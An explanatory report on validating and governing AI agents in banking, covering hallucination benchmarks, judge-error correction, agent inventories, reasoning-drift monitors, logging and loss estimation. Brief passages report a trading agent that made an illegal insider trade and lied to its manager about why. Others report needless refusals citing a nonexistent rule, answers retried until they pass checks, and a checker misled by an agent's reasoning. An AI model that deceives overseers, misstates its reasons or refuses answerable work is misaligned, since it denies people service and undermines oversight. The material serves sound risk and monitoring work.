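Spörer (2026) tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* A search program gave each model the five passages that seemed most relevant, and a language model graded the answers against a human answer key. Accuracy measures whether the answer is correct and complete, and the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the source does not support.

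| Who answered | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5% | 0.13% |
| Human annotators | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 3 | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 0.08% |

Kimi and Mistral differ by about two points in accuracy but a hundredfold in unsupported claims, so a bank that chose by accuracy alone could easily pick the wrong one. The comparison with people favors the models, because the models' figures exclude questions where the search failed, while the annotators had to find the passages themselves.

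Across all twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they were not. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on harder questions about American company filings. With the correct passages, GPT-5 with web search fully answered about 43% of questions on one document and 44% of those comparing companies. With passages from the best of several search methods, GPT-5 fully answered 26% and 11% on smaller samples. Human experts scored 92% and 83%. Many of the models' other answers were incomplete but not false, so these figures don't measure hallucination alone, but they suggest that a bank may gain more from improving its agent's document search than from changing its language model.

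Spörer does not count a figure from the wrong row or year as a hallucination, because the figure appears in the source. That distinction helps developers find the cause of an error, but using the wrong year's revenue can still lead to a bad loan. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, shows how easily a check can miss such errors. Ten small models that run on a single consumer graphics card answered 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings, and had to give the page and an exact quotation containing the number. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, correctly answered 82.7% of the questions that had an answer in the pages supplied.

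Software then checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the number. Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 passed every check but were wrong. In the basic setup, 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% came from the wrong period or column. One model quoted the right line of a Bank of America filing but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145, which was in the next column.

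Telling a model which check it had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but never reduced the wrong answers that passed the checks. For four models, it significantly increased them. A bank that lets its agent retry until an answer passes will therefore select answers that pass, some of which will be wrong. A better checker would also require the column heading and the unit.

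Hallucination rates in actual use can be much higher. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on a field test of a Korean financial chatbot. Reviewers flagged 960 of 2,265 answers, inspected 434 of those in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Applying that share to all the flagged answers implies a hallucination rate of about 21.9%. Excluding irrelevant answers and needless refusals, the rate is about 19%. In 65 of the 224 cases, the chatbot had answered although its documents did not contain the answer. The test included some attempts to trick the chatbot, so ordinary customers might see fewer errors.

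Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. Errors in units and time periods will probably remain a concern for longer, because they look exactly like correct answers.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To measure the dispute agent's hallucination rate, validators take a random sample of its letters and split each one into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "We credited $84 on 3 May because the hotel charged you twice" contains an amount, a date and a reason. Validators check each claim against the original records, such as the card transactions, the payment log or the current policy. They don't count the agent's own notes as evidence, since the notes may contain the same mistake.

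A person or a second language model then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. If the second model resembles the first, it may make the same errors. A program can check some claims without a language model, for example by redoing a sum or looking up a payment. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system called FinGround that sorts claims into six financial types and verifies each type differently.

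Finally, the validators divide the number of unsupported claims by the total. This rate can understate how many letters contain errors. If 4% of claims are false and each letter contains five claims, about 18% of letters, or nearly 3,700 a month, contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors are independent. Validators should therefore also report the share of letters with at least one false claim. An agent can lower its rate by adding harmless true sentences, so validators should count only claims that matter to the customer. They also need a separate check for omissions, because a letter that leaves out the appeal deadline can still contain no unsupported claims.

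### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that misses some false claims and flags some true ones gives the wrong total of false claims. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of true ones (its specificity). If it flags 8% of all claims, only 4% are actually false.

To see why, let t be the true share of false claims, m the share that the judge flags, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge flags a share s of the false claims and a share 1 − c of the true ones:

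m = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives m = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × t. Subtracting 1 − c from both sides and dividing by s + c − 1 gives the formula:

t = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the figures above, t = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. In a sample of 1,000 claims, 40 are false and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 true claims, so 48 of its 80 flags are mistakes.

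This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate s and c by having people label a separate sample and comparing their labels with the judge's. A random sample of 500 claims would contain only about 20 false ones, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity, so validators need to find or plant more. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, which would make the sensitivity estimate too high.

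The correction is sensitive to small errors in c. If the judge clears 190 of 200 true claims, its specificity could plausibly be from about 91% to 97%. The formula corrects the measured 8% rate to zero if specificity is 92%, and to 6.5% if it is 97%. A bank should report that range along with the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, which happens when the judge does little better than guessing.

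Published judge scores can also mislead, because test designers often use equal numbers of true and false answers. In the balanced test that Cho and colleagues ran, GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the hallucinations and cleared about 89% of the sound answers, so 88% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. If only 4% of answers were false and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 13.5% of all answers, and only about 23% of those flags would be right.

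Sensitivity also depends on the type of error. The judge that Chen and colleagues first tested missed 7% of false numbers but 38% of reasoning errors. If a new version of the dispute agent made reasoning errors instead of number errors, and its true error rate stayed at 4%, the share of claims that the judge correctly flags would fall from 3.7% to 2.5%. The agent would wrongly appear to have improved. Validators should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity again for each new version of the agent. Chen and colleagues raised their judge's accuracy from 80% to 96% with better instructions, but that judge could see the correct answer, which a bank monitoring live letters does not have. About 89% of the test answers were hallucinations, so a judge that flagged every answer would have been about 89% accurate.

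No formula can correct for a judge that never flags an error. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that took food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 defects, so s = 0 and c = 1, and the formula divides by zero. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judging model noted possible bugs in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. A bank can find such a fault by planting a few obvious errors and checking that somebody receives an alert.

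### Refusals and thresholds

The easiest way to lower an agent's error rate is to have it answer fewer questions. Cho and colleagues had two older models respond in 404 customer dialogues each. GPT-4o gave fewer answers with unsupported content than Gemini 2.5 Flash (27 compared with 63), but it also refused 186 questions that it could have answered, while Gemini refused three.

A fair test therefore includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes sets of five questions about documents such as SR 11-7. One question in each set has no answer in the text, and the model should reply that the document does not provide one. Validators can then report wrong answers, needless refusals and missed refusals separately. They should also check the reason given for each refusal, because some of the bad responses that Sethi and colleagues found were refusals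 that cited a nonexistent rule.

Refusals can also depend on how the bank reaches the model. Spörer found that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 ordinary financial questions through its developer's own service, including six about Nintendo, but answered all 20 through another company's connection. Validators should test the connection the bank will use.

How cautious an agent should be depends on what an error would cost. Suppose the bank spends $15 each time a person answers a question. If a wrong statement about an appeal deadline could cost the customer a $500 claim, the agent should pass the question to staff whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 15/500, or 3%. If a wrong answer about branch hours would cost someone $5, the agent should always answer, because the error would cost less than using staff. This rule needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error, and the models in Nandula's test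 gave no confidence score. A bank can instead use the error rate it has measured for each type of question.

### When no single answer is right

Outcomes analysis is of little use for much financial writing, because no later event shows whether the writing was right. If an agent suggests that a customer pay off a credit card before buying shares and the shares then double, the advice may still have been sensible.

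Even questions about published facts can have more than one defensible answer. When Spörer asked twenty models for Unilever's business segments, only two matched the answer key. The key listed five areas for strategic growth, but Unilever's report also named three formal reporting segments. An analyst could reasonably have given those three, so some of the apparent errors may be due to the question's ambiguity.

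One alternative is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) scores research agents this way. GPT-5.5 earned 60% on questions based on annual reports and 54% on those based on companies' announcements of single events. A rubric for the dispute agent's letters might require the decision, the reason, the amount and the deadline for appeal, and forbid any promise the bank has not approved.

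Advice also contains claims that have right answers. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), a study of personal-finance advice, found factual errors most often on regulated subjects such as taxes and insurance, and least often on budgeting and debt. Validators can check each claim about tax rules and have experts judge the recommendation. If two experts independently accept 90% of each other's recommendations and 70% of the agent's, the bank can compare the agent with the experts even when there is no single correct answer. Customer complaints and staff corrections add evidence later, although customers rarely complain about bad advice they liked.

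### How errors grow from one step to the next

Because errors build up over an agent's steps, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many steps a task can have before too many attempts fail. They first assume independent steps, each correct with probability p, and an agent that never corrects a mistake. Setting p^t equal to a required success rate r and taking logarithms gives the longest task that meets it:

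t = ln(r) / ln(p)

If a bank wants 95% of cases free of errors, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step can take only five steps. At 99.9% per step, it can take 51.

A model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

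Better reasoning doesn't help if the agent has no reason to doubt an earlier figure. Suppose a lookup returns a blank amount and the dispute agent fills in $480. It then credits $480, which is under the limit, and writes a letter that passes every check against the payment log. Only the original card record shows that the charge was $84, so the payment software should compare the amount with that record before it pays.

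## Keeping an inventory and a record of what agents do

A credit scorecard needs one entry in a bank's model inventory, and the entry stays accurate until someone changes the scorecard. The dispute agent is harder to describe because its language model, instructions, dispute policy and tools can each change separately. Suppose it also uses a fraud score run by the fraud department. If each of these five parts changes four times a year, the agent runs in up to 21 configurations during the year, and an entry that staff update annually describes only one of them.

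### An inventory built as a graph

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose replacing the inventory list with a graph that software keeps up to date. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from it to any agent that uses its output. Programs scan the agents' configuration files for the language model's version, the tools, the declared dependencies and a hash of the instructions (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes). An agent cannot start unless its status in the inventory is "validated".

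The scan does not cover the documents an agent retrieves, so it would miss an edit to the dispute policy. A bank should fingerprint those documents too. The graph is also complete only if developers declare every dependency. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, suggests rating an agent by the tools it actually calls and the data it reads. A bank could also use the logs of those calls and reads to find undeclared dependencies.

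Narayanan and Nagaraj rate each agent's own risk with this formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential harm, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the weights for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights range from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, the strictest, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3.

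For the dispute agent, suppose I is 6. A is 4, because staff see only the exceptions. The agent has three tools that read internal data, two that make reversible changes (credits and case closures, at 2.5 each) and one irreversible tool, which sends letters, so T is 11.5. R is then 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 11.5, or 19.0, which puts the agent in Tier 2. If the bank had set I at 4, R would be 14.2 and the agent would drop to Tier 3, so the tier still depends on one person's estimate of harm.

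The cap on T keeps harmless agents with many tools out of the higher tiers. For example, an indexing agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2. Tools can still raise an agent's tier, though. One of Narayanan and Nagaraj's examples, an agent that reports on capital, scores 24 without its tools and 29 with them, which moves it from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but they prove only that tools alone can't move an agent out of Tier 3.

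### When one part fails or changes

If an agent fails its tests, the inventory blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. A second score shows how badly the failure affects each one:

Composite score = R + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

This score helps staff decide where to look first and has no effect on which agents the inventory blocks.

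Suppose the bank adds the fraud score to the graph, with an arrow to the dispute agent. Another arrow runs from the dispute agent to a reporting agent, which summarizes complaints for managers and has an R of 5. Validators then find that the fraud score no longer separates fraudsters from honest customers. The dispute agent has one failure upstream, so its score rises from 19 to 34. The reporting agent has one failed and one blocked component upstream, so its score rises from 5 to 25, and both agents stop.

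If the vendor instead releases a new version of the language model, the blocking rule does not apply because nothing has failed. A separate rule suspends the dispute agent until it passes its tests again. For a Tier 2 agent, these tests include at least 200 sample runs, and people must read the reasoning in at least 20 of them. By default, the inventory checks a Tier 2 agent's model version only once a day, so about 670 cases could run on the new version before anyone noticed. Checking the version with every response would be safer.

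Blocking every dependent agent is simple but can stop work that could safely continue. If the dispute agent uses the fraud score only for claims above $300, the bank could send those claims to staff and let the agent handle the rest. Blocking is more disruptive when agents share a language model, because one update would suspend all ten agents that run on it, and replacing the dispute agent alone would take 28 people. The inventory should therefore record what each agent can still do safely without each of its dependencies.

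Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their rules on a simulated inventory of 17 agents with 15 dependencies. When they made a trade-execution agent fail, the software blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the test shows that the code works but not that blocking prevents losses.

### Detecting drift in an agent's reasoning

The same framework monitors the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. A separate model converts the reasoning from each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The bank averages the embeddings from its validation runs to get g, and those from the latest 100 live runs to get p. It then calculates the drift:

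D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| × |p|)

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. To set a threshold, the bank repeatedly draws random samples from the validation runs and measures how much D varies by chance. If live drift exceeds the threshold, a person reads some of the recent reasoning. If it exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the inventory suspends the agent. In the simulation, the threshold for Tier 2 agents was about 0.03, so the averages would have to be about 14 degrees apart to trigger a review and about 17 degrees apart to trigger a suspension.

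The random samples must be the same size as the samples the monitor will compare in use. When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead compared two halves of the validation runs, about 90% of unchanged Tier 1 agents set off an alarm, because an average of 100 live runs is noisier than an average of 250.

With the right sample sizes, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. But the simulation used random numbers as embeddings and did not run a language model, and the added drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The result supports the statistical method but does not show that real agents' reasoning shifts detectably before they cause harm. The method would also miss rare failures, because one disastrous run in a hundred barely changes the average.

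### What an agent's file should contain

A graph shows what an agent depends on, but validators also need a file that someone new to the agent can follow. The table lists possible contents of that file for the dispute agent, along with an event that would make each item out of date.

| Item | Dispute agent | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and forbidden uses | Handles disputed card payments; does not advise on loans | A manager assigns it a new kind of case |
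| Permissions | Reads the complaining customer's transactions; credits up to $500 | Someone widens its database access |
| Versions | Language model, instructions, policy, tools and fraud score, each with a date | Any of the five changes |
| Test evidence | Results on ordinary, rare and hostile cases, with the configuration tested | Any of the five changes |
| Known limits | Often misreads scanned receipts; untested on complaints in Spanish | Staff discover a new kind of error |
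| Owner | A named manager and a deputy | Either one changes jobs |
| Stop procedure | Who can switch it off, who takes over its cases, and the date of the last drill | The bank no longer has enough staff to take over |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that each entry in an agent inventory also include a bounded claim and evidence for it. "The agent never credits more than $500 for one disputed charge" is a good claim because a validator can try to disprove it, whereas "The agent handles disputes accurately" is too vague to test. If vendors used the same format, a bank could compare their agents without first learning each vendor's vocabulary.

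### What developers publish

The best-known public documents are system cards, in which developers describe a model's or product's tests and risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information on 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents.

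On the 13 business platforms for automating office work, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Four of the 30 agents could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once. A bank that wanted to stop its dispute agent on such a platform would have to stop its other agents there too.

The Index may understate what a bank can learn, because Staufer and colleagues used public information up to the end of 2025 and only four developers sent substantive corrections. A large customer can demand more information under a confidentiality agreement. But disclosure about the underlying models has not been improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the average score on a separate transparency index for AI developers fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

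Even a complete system card lacks most of what a validator needs to know. It may report how well a model resists hidden instructions or whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but the developer has never seen the bank's dispute policy or payment software. Validators can use the card to choose what to test, but they have to produce the rest of the file themselves.

### Recording a single decision

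Ren and colleagues offer a simple test of an agent's records, which is whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from them without asking the agent. For the customer whose hotel charged her twice, the bank would need:

- her complaint, and the instructions and dispute policy as they stood that day
- the version and settings of the language model
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
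- any notes the agent read from earlier cases
- the credit, the letter and any approval by staff

It is easy to forget to log the notes an agent keeps from earlier cases. In an invented example by Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a false headline about Nvidia, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares two days later and again two days after that. A reviewer can connect the second purchase to the headline only if the log includes the stored belief. With that record, the reviewer can find both purchases and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. None of the studies Ren and colleagues surveyed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision.

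Narayanan and Nagaraj would log a hash of the input. A bank can use the hash to prove that a complaint has changed but not to recover its wording, so it also has to keep the complaint itself.

Reviewers also have to be able to trust the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), the manual for an agent recorder, states that "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that a later alteration breaks the chain of hashes. This does not reveal a tool call that never reached the log. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. Repeated runs still appeared to match perfectly, because each record lacked the same call. Checking the records for required tools exposed the gap in 24 of the runs, while comparing them with a second record, made as each tool finished, exposed it in all 48. A bank can likewise compare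 the dispute agent's log with the payment software's log.

Engineers can replay a run exactly from a complete log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that returns the recorded responses from the language model and the tools instead of requesting new ones. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), this works if the code and settings are unchanged, the rest of the software is deterministic, the log contains every outside response, and the software checks that each new request matches the recorded one. A bank could replay a case this way even after the vendor withdrew the model. The replay would show how a bad credit went through, but not how likely the agent was to grant it again.

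### Running the same case again

To find out how likely a decision was, the bank has to run the case several times with the live language model. Results can differ even if the bank turns off the random choice of words, because the vendor's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculations and change which word the model chooses. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests with randomness turned off.

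Khatchadourian and Franco did 480 runs on financial tasks. With randomness off, two small models always repeated their output exactly, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored only 12.5% for consistency. They concluded that such large models were unfit for regulated work, but that is too strong a conclusion from five models and a test that counts a changed comma as a failure. Repeatability also depends on the server. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) reports that a model on the researchers' own server, with software set up for repeatable results, gave identical replies in over 99.8% of calls made weeks apart. A bank that rents its language model usually can't choose the server software.

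When newer agents are given the same case again, they usually reach the same decision but often take different steps. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases about suspicious transactions and faulty data. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for each case. With three runs, the lowest possible share is 33%.

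| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order every time and always passed the problem to a person. But it worded its searches of the records of past fixes differently, and the first search found nothing while the other two found an entry about 50 similar cases. Other differences were harmless, such as a reworded reason for involving a person.

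*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found that three runs of leading models on the same data all reached the same conclusion 70% to 85% of the time. This measure is stricter than Khatchadourian's because it counts only cases where all three runs agree. There were only two possible conclusions, so two runs still matched when the three disagreed. On Khatchadourian's measure, the scores would be 90% to 95%, compared with Khatchadourian's 94% to 95%.

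As with pass^k, full agreement becomes less likely with more runs. A bank comparing two vendors should therefore run each agent the same number of times, as Khatchadourian advises in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026).

Researchers know less about which differences matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents were right 90% of the time when they used tools consistently and 61% when they did not, while differences in the arguments passed to the tools had no clear effect. A bank shouldn't apply the finding about arguments to payments, where the arguments are the amount and the account. A consistent agent can also be wrong. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a model chose "investigate" all three times, although the rule required it to escalate.

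### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not give the real reason for the action. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent made an illegal insider trade and gave its manager a false reason. In another study they cite, models' explanations of which financial data mattered did not match the data that drove their answers. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept this problem and treat a change in written reasoning only as a sign that someone should investigate.

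An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a model that checks the agent's work. Khatchadourian asked a checking model whether an agent should process a referral offer that had already expired. It wrongly approved 18 of 20 requests when it could see the agent's reasoning, but only one of 20 when it could not. This was a single case, and removing the reasoning also shortened the text, so the cause is uncertain. Another checking model rejected the expired offer every time. A bank can easily test its own checker with and without the agent's reasoning.

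A better way to find out why an agent acted is to change one fact and run the case again. If the dispute agent writes that it credited $84 because the hotel charged the customer twice, validators can remove the second charge from a copy of the records and run the case 20 times. If the agent still grants the credit in most runs, its explanation was wrong. The written reasoning still helps validators choose which fact to change. But some vendors provide only a summary of the reasoning or none, which would also weaken the drift monitor.

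### How much to keep and who reads it

Storing the logs is the smallest cost. If each dispute's log takes up 200 kilobytes, seven years of logs would need about 340 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Reading them costs far more. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the agent's 670 daily cases would occupy 14 people full time, half as many as it would take to handle the disputes without the agent.

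The bank therefore has to select cases for review, and its automatic checks on credits and letters are a better guide than changes in the agent's steps. In Khatchadourian's July tests, the steps varied in about two-thirds of the cases where all three decisions matched. Staff should also read a random sample, because the automatic checks find only the errors that someone thought to look for. Ren and colleagues suggest having a second agent draft findings for a person to check against the log. This agent would be built on a different language model and unable to alter the records. Nobody has tested their design.

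Existing rules don't settle how long to keep all this. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and American securities rules require brokers to store electronic records so that any change leaves a trace. Ren and colleagues point out that neither specifies whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and reasoning count as records. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest keeping agent logs for as long as the bank keeps its other model records, typically about seven years.

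Seven years is a long time to keep a second copy of customers' complaints and card transactions, so a reasonable compromise is to split the log. The bank could keep versions, tool names, amounts, times and approvals for seven years, with a code in place of the customer's name. It could store the complaint, the letter and the retrieved transactions separately, let few people read them, and delete them once the customer can no longer appeal. After the deletion, the bank could still show which version of the agent paid the $84 and when, but it could no longer rerun the case. Validators should therefore choose the disputes they want as future test cases before the deletion date and remove the personal details from them.

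## Estimating the loss an agent could cause

The dispute agent's logs show what it has cost the bank so far, but to set the agent's limits, the bank also has to estimate what it could cost. Without that estimate, a board can't judge whether a $500 credit limit is sensible or which risk tier the agent belongs in. Financial firms often state their risk appetite as the chance of losing more than a chosen amount. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), this is why they put so much effort into estimating how likely losses are. Banks also use such estimates to decide how much capital they need, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

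### Ordinary errors and one faulty update

Suppose the dispute agent wrongly grants a credit in 0.5% of its 20,000 monthly cases, and the bank recovers none of the money. At $120 each, those 100 mistakes cost $12,000 a month. This is the expected loss, the average over many months.

If the mistakes are independent, the monthly total stays close to that average. In 95% of months the agent will grant no more than about 116 wrong credits, so the loss will be below about $14,000. That figure is the 95% value-at-risk (VaR). VaR does not measure how large the losses are in the worst 5% of months. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in those months, and here it is about $14,500.

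A vendor's faulty update could do much more damage. If it makes the agent grant wrong credits in half of the roughly 667 cases it handles in a day, the bank loses about $40,000, which is more than it loses to ordinary mistakes in three months. The table shows how the monthly figures change if such an update arrives in 2% of months.

| Monthly loss | Independent errors only | With a faulty update in 2% of months |
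|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $12,000 | $12,800 |
| 95% VaR | $14,000 | $14,200 |
| 95% CVaR | $14,500 | $29,600 |
| 99% VaR | $14,800 | $52,000 |

The 95% VaR hardly moves, because faulty updates arrive in fewer than 5% of months, but the CVaR doubles.

The bank needs separate estimates for the two kinds of loss. Validators can measure the 0.5% error rate on a random sample of cases. They cannot use a sample from the current version, however large, to estimate how often the vendor will release a faulty update, how many cases it will spoil or how soon staff will notice. If staff take a week to notice, the loss is $280,000. Suspending the agent once a day's credits pass $120,000 would not help, because a full day of average credits would not reach that amount.

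### Adapting the formula for bad loans

Banks already have a formula for the expected loss on a loan:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

If a borrower owes $10,000, has a 3% chance of defaulting and would repay 40% of the debt after a default, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.60 × $10,000, or $180. Banks cover this through the interest they charge. They also hold capital against much larger losses, up to a level that losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand.

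Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for agents:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee calculate the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before a person checks the work. With ten steps and h at 0.05%, the probability is about 0.5%, the rate assumed for the dispute agent. Doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although they write that the probability rises faster than the number of steps.

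Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share the bank cannot undo. If the bank notices half of its wrong credits in time and gets the money back in 80% of those cases, it recovers 40% overall, and a wrong $120 credit costs it $72 on average. Blast radius is how much the action can reach. A wrong credit affects one account, but an agent with broad database access could affect every customer's records. Nagaraj and Lee include permissions that the agent holds but normally doesn't use, because an attacker may use them.

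Multiplying the factors' averages underestimates the loss if the factors get worse together. Suppose the bank recovers 40% of wrong credits on 29 ordinary days but only 10% on the day of the faulty update, because staff cannot seek repayment from 333 customers at once. The month's loss is about $43,000, but multiplying the month's average error rate by the average share not recovered gives only about $31,500.

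Attacks can have a stronger effect, because an attacker may cause more harmful actions, hide them and widen their reach at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of them under attack. The average loss per session was $1,775, whereas multiplying the averages gave $838. Of the 1% of sessions with the largest losses, 98% were under attack.

The simulation also shows that the choice between VaR and CVaR can determine whether a bank approves an agent. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 on losses at the 99% level. As they added human review and ways to reverse actions, VaR fell below the limit, so a bank that looked only at VaR would have approved the agent. CVaR stayed above the limit because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 remained.

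### Why capital cannot cover everything

Capital can replace money a bank loses, but it can't undo the harm from a misdirected letter. The $12,000 estimate leaves out such harms because they have no agreed price. Nagaraj and Lee therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. Instead of a capital requirement, they calculate the cheapest combination of review, reversal and prevention that keeps the agent within every limit. Prevention means making an action impossible, such as by removing a permission.

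The main result for a single agent is that review and reversal may never be enough, however much the bank spends on them. If an irreversible transfer costs at least M and happens with probability p, CVaR at confidence level c is at least M × p / (1 − c), as long as p is no greater than 1 − c. Only prevention can lower this minimum. With M at $50,000, p at 0.59% and c at 99%, it is about $29,700, far above the $2,500 limit.

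The result holds only if review cannot stop the transfer before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this assumption, and in their simulation reviewers can block harmful actions. If reviewers stopped 95% of the transfers, the minimum would fall to about $1,500 and would no longer prove that prevention is necessary. For the dispute agent, the assumption fits letters that go out immediately but not credits above $500, which staff approve first.

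### Measuring what the agent is unsure of

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) models an agent as a decision-maker that cannot see the full state of the world. For example, the dispute agent can't see whether a rise in claims is ordinary or part of a fraud campaign. An agent assigns a probability to each possible state, acts on those probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives.

Suppose yesterday's probability of a campaign was 10%. The bank assumes that an ordinary day has a 5% chance of being followed by a campaign, and that a campaign has an 80% chance of lasting another day. Before any new evidence, today's probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5%. A language model then reads today's claims and puts the probability at 70%. Dixon combines the two with a filter:

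new belief in a state ∝ (language model's probability)^η × belief before the evidence

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the language model affects the filter's result. When η is 0, the language model has no effect and the probability stays at 12.5%. The probability rises to 18% when η is 0.5 and to 25% when η is 1.

Dixon turns these beliefs into a risk score called Belief-at-Risk:

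Belief-at-Risk = entropy × (1 + drift) × CVaR

Entropy measures uncertainty, from 0 when the agent is sure of one state to 1 when it considers all states equally likely. Drift measures how far the beliefs have moved since the previous period. In the example, η is 0.5, entropy is 0.68 and drift is 0.03. If CVaR is $40,000, the score is about $27,900.

The formula has a serious flaw: it gives almost the lowest possible score to an agent that is confident but wrong. If the agent assigns a 99.9% probability to there being no campaign and has not revised that estimate, the score falls to about $460, even in the middle of a campaign. Dixon warns that a confident agent with a wrong model of the world can be high risk. A bank would also have to check whether events the agent rates as 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Dixon recommends the Brier score for this, which averages the squared gaps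 between probabilities and outcomes, but he reports no Brier score for his experiment. A companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), proposes validating an agent's beliefs, forecasts and actions separately.

Dixon then lowers the score to allow for controls. If human approval cuts unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, he counts the control as 80% effective and keeps 20% of the original risk. This calculation ignores the size of incidents, so it would overstate the benefit if approvers caught 80 small errors and missed 20 large ones. Small samples can also overstate the benefit. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, includes an invented test in which harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a control and one of 80 with it. The measured reduction is 96%, but the true reduction could be as low as 59% after allowing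 for chance.

### What Dixon's experiment tested

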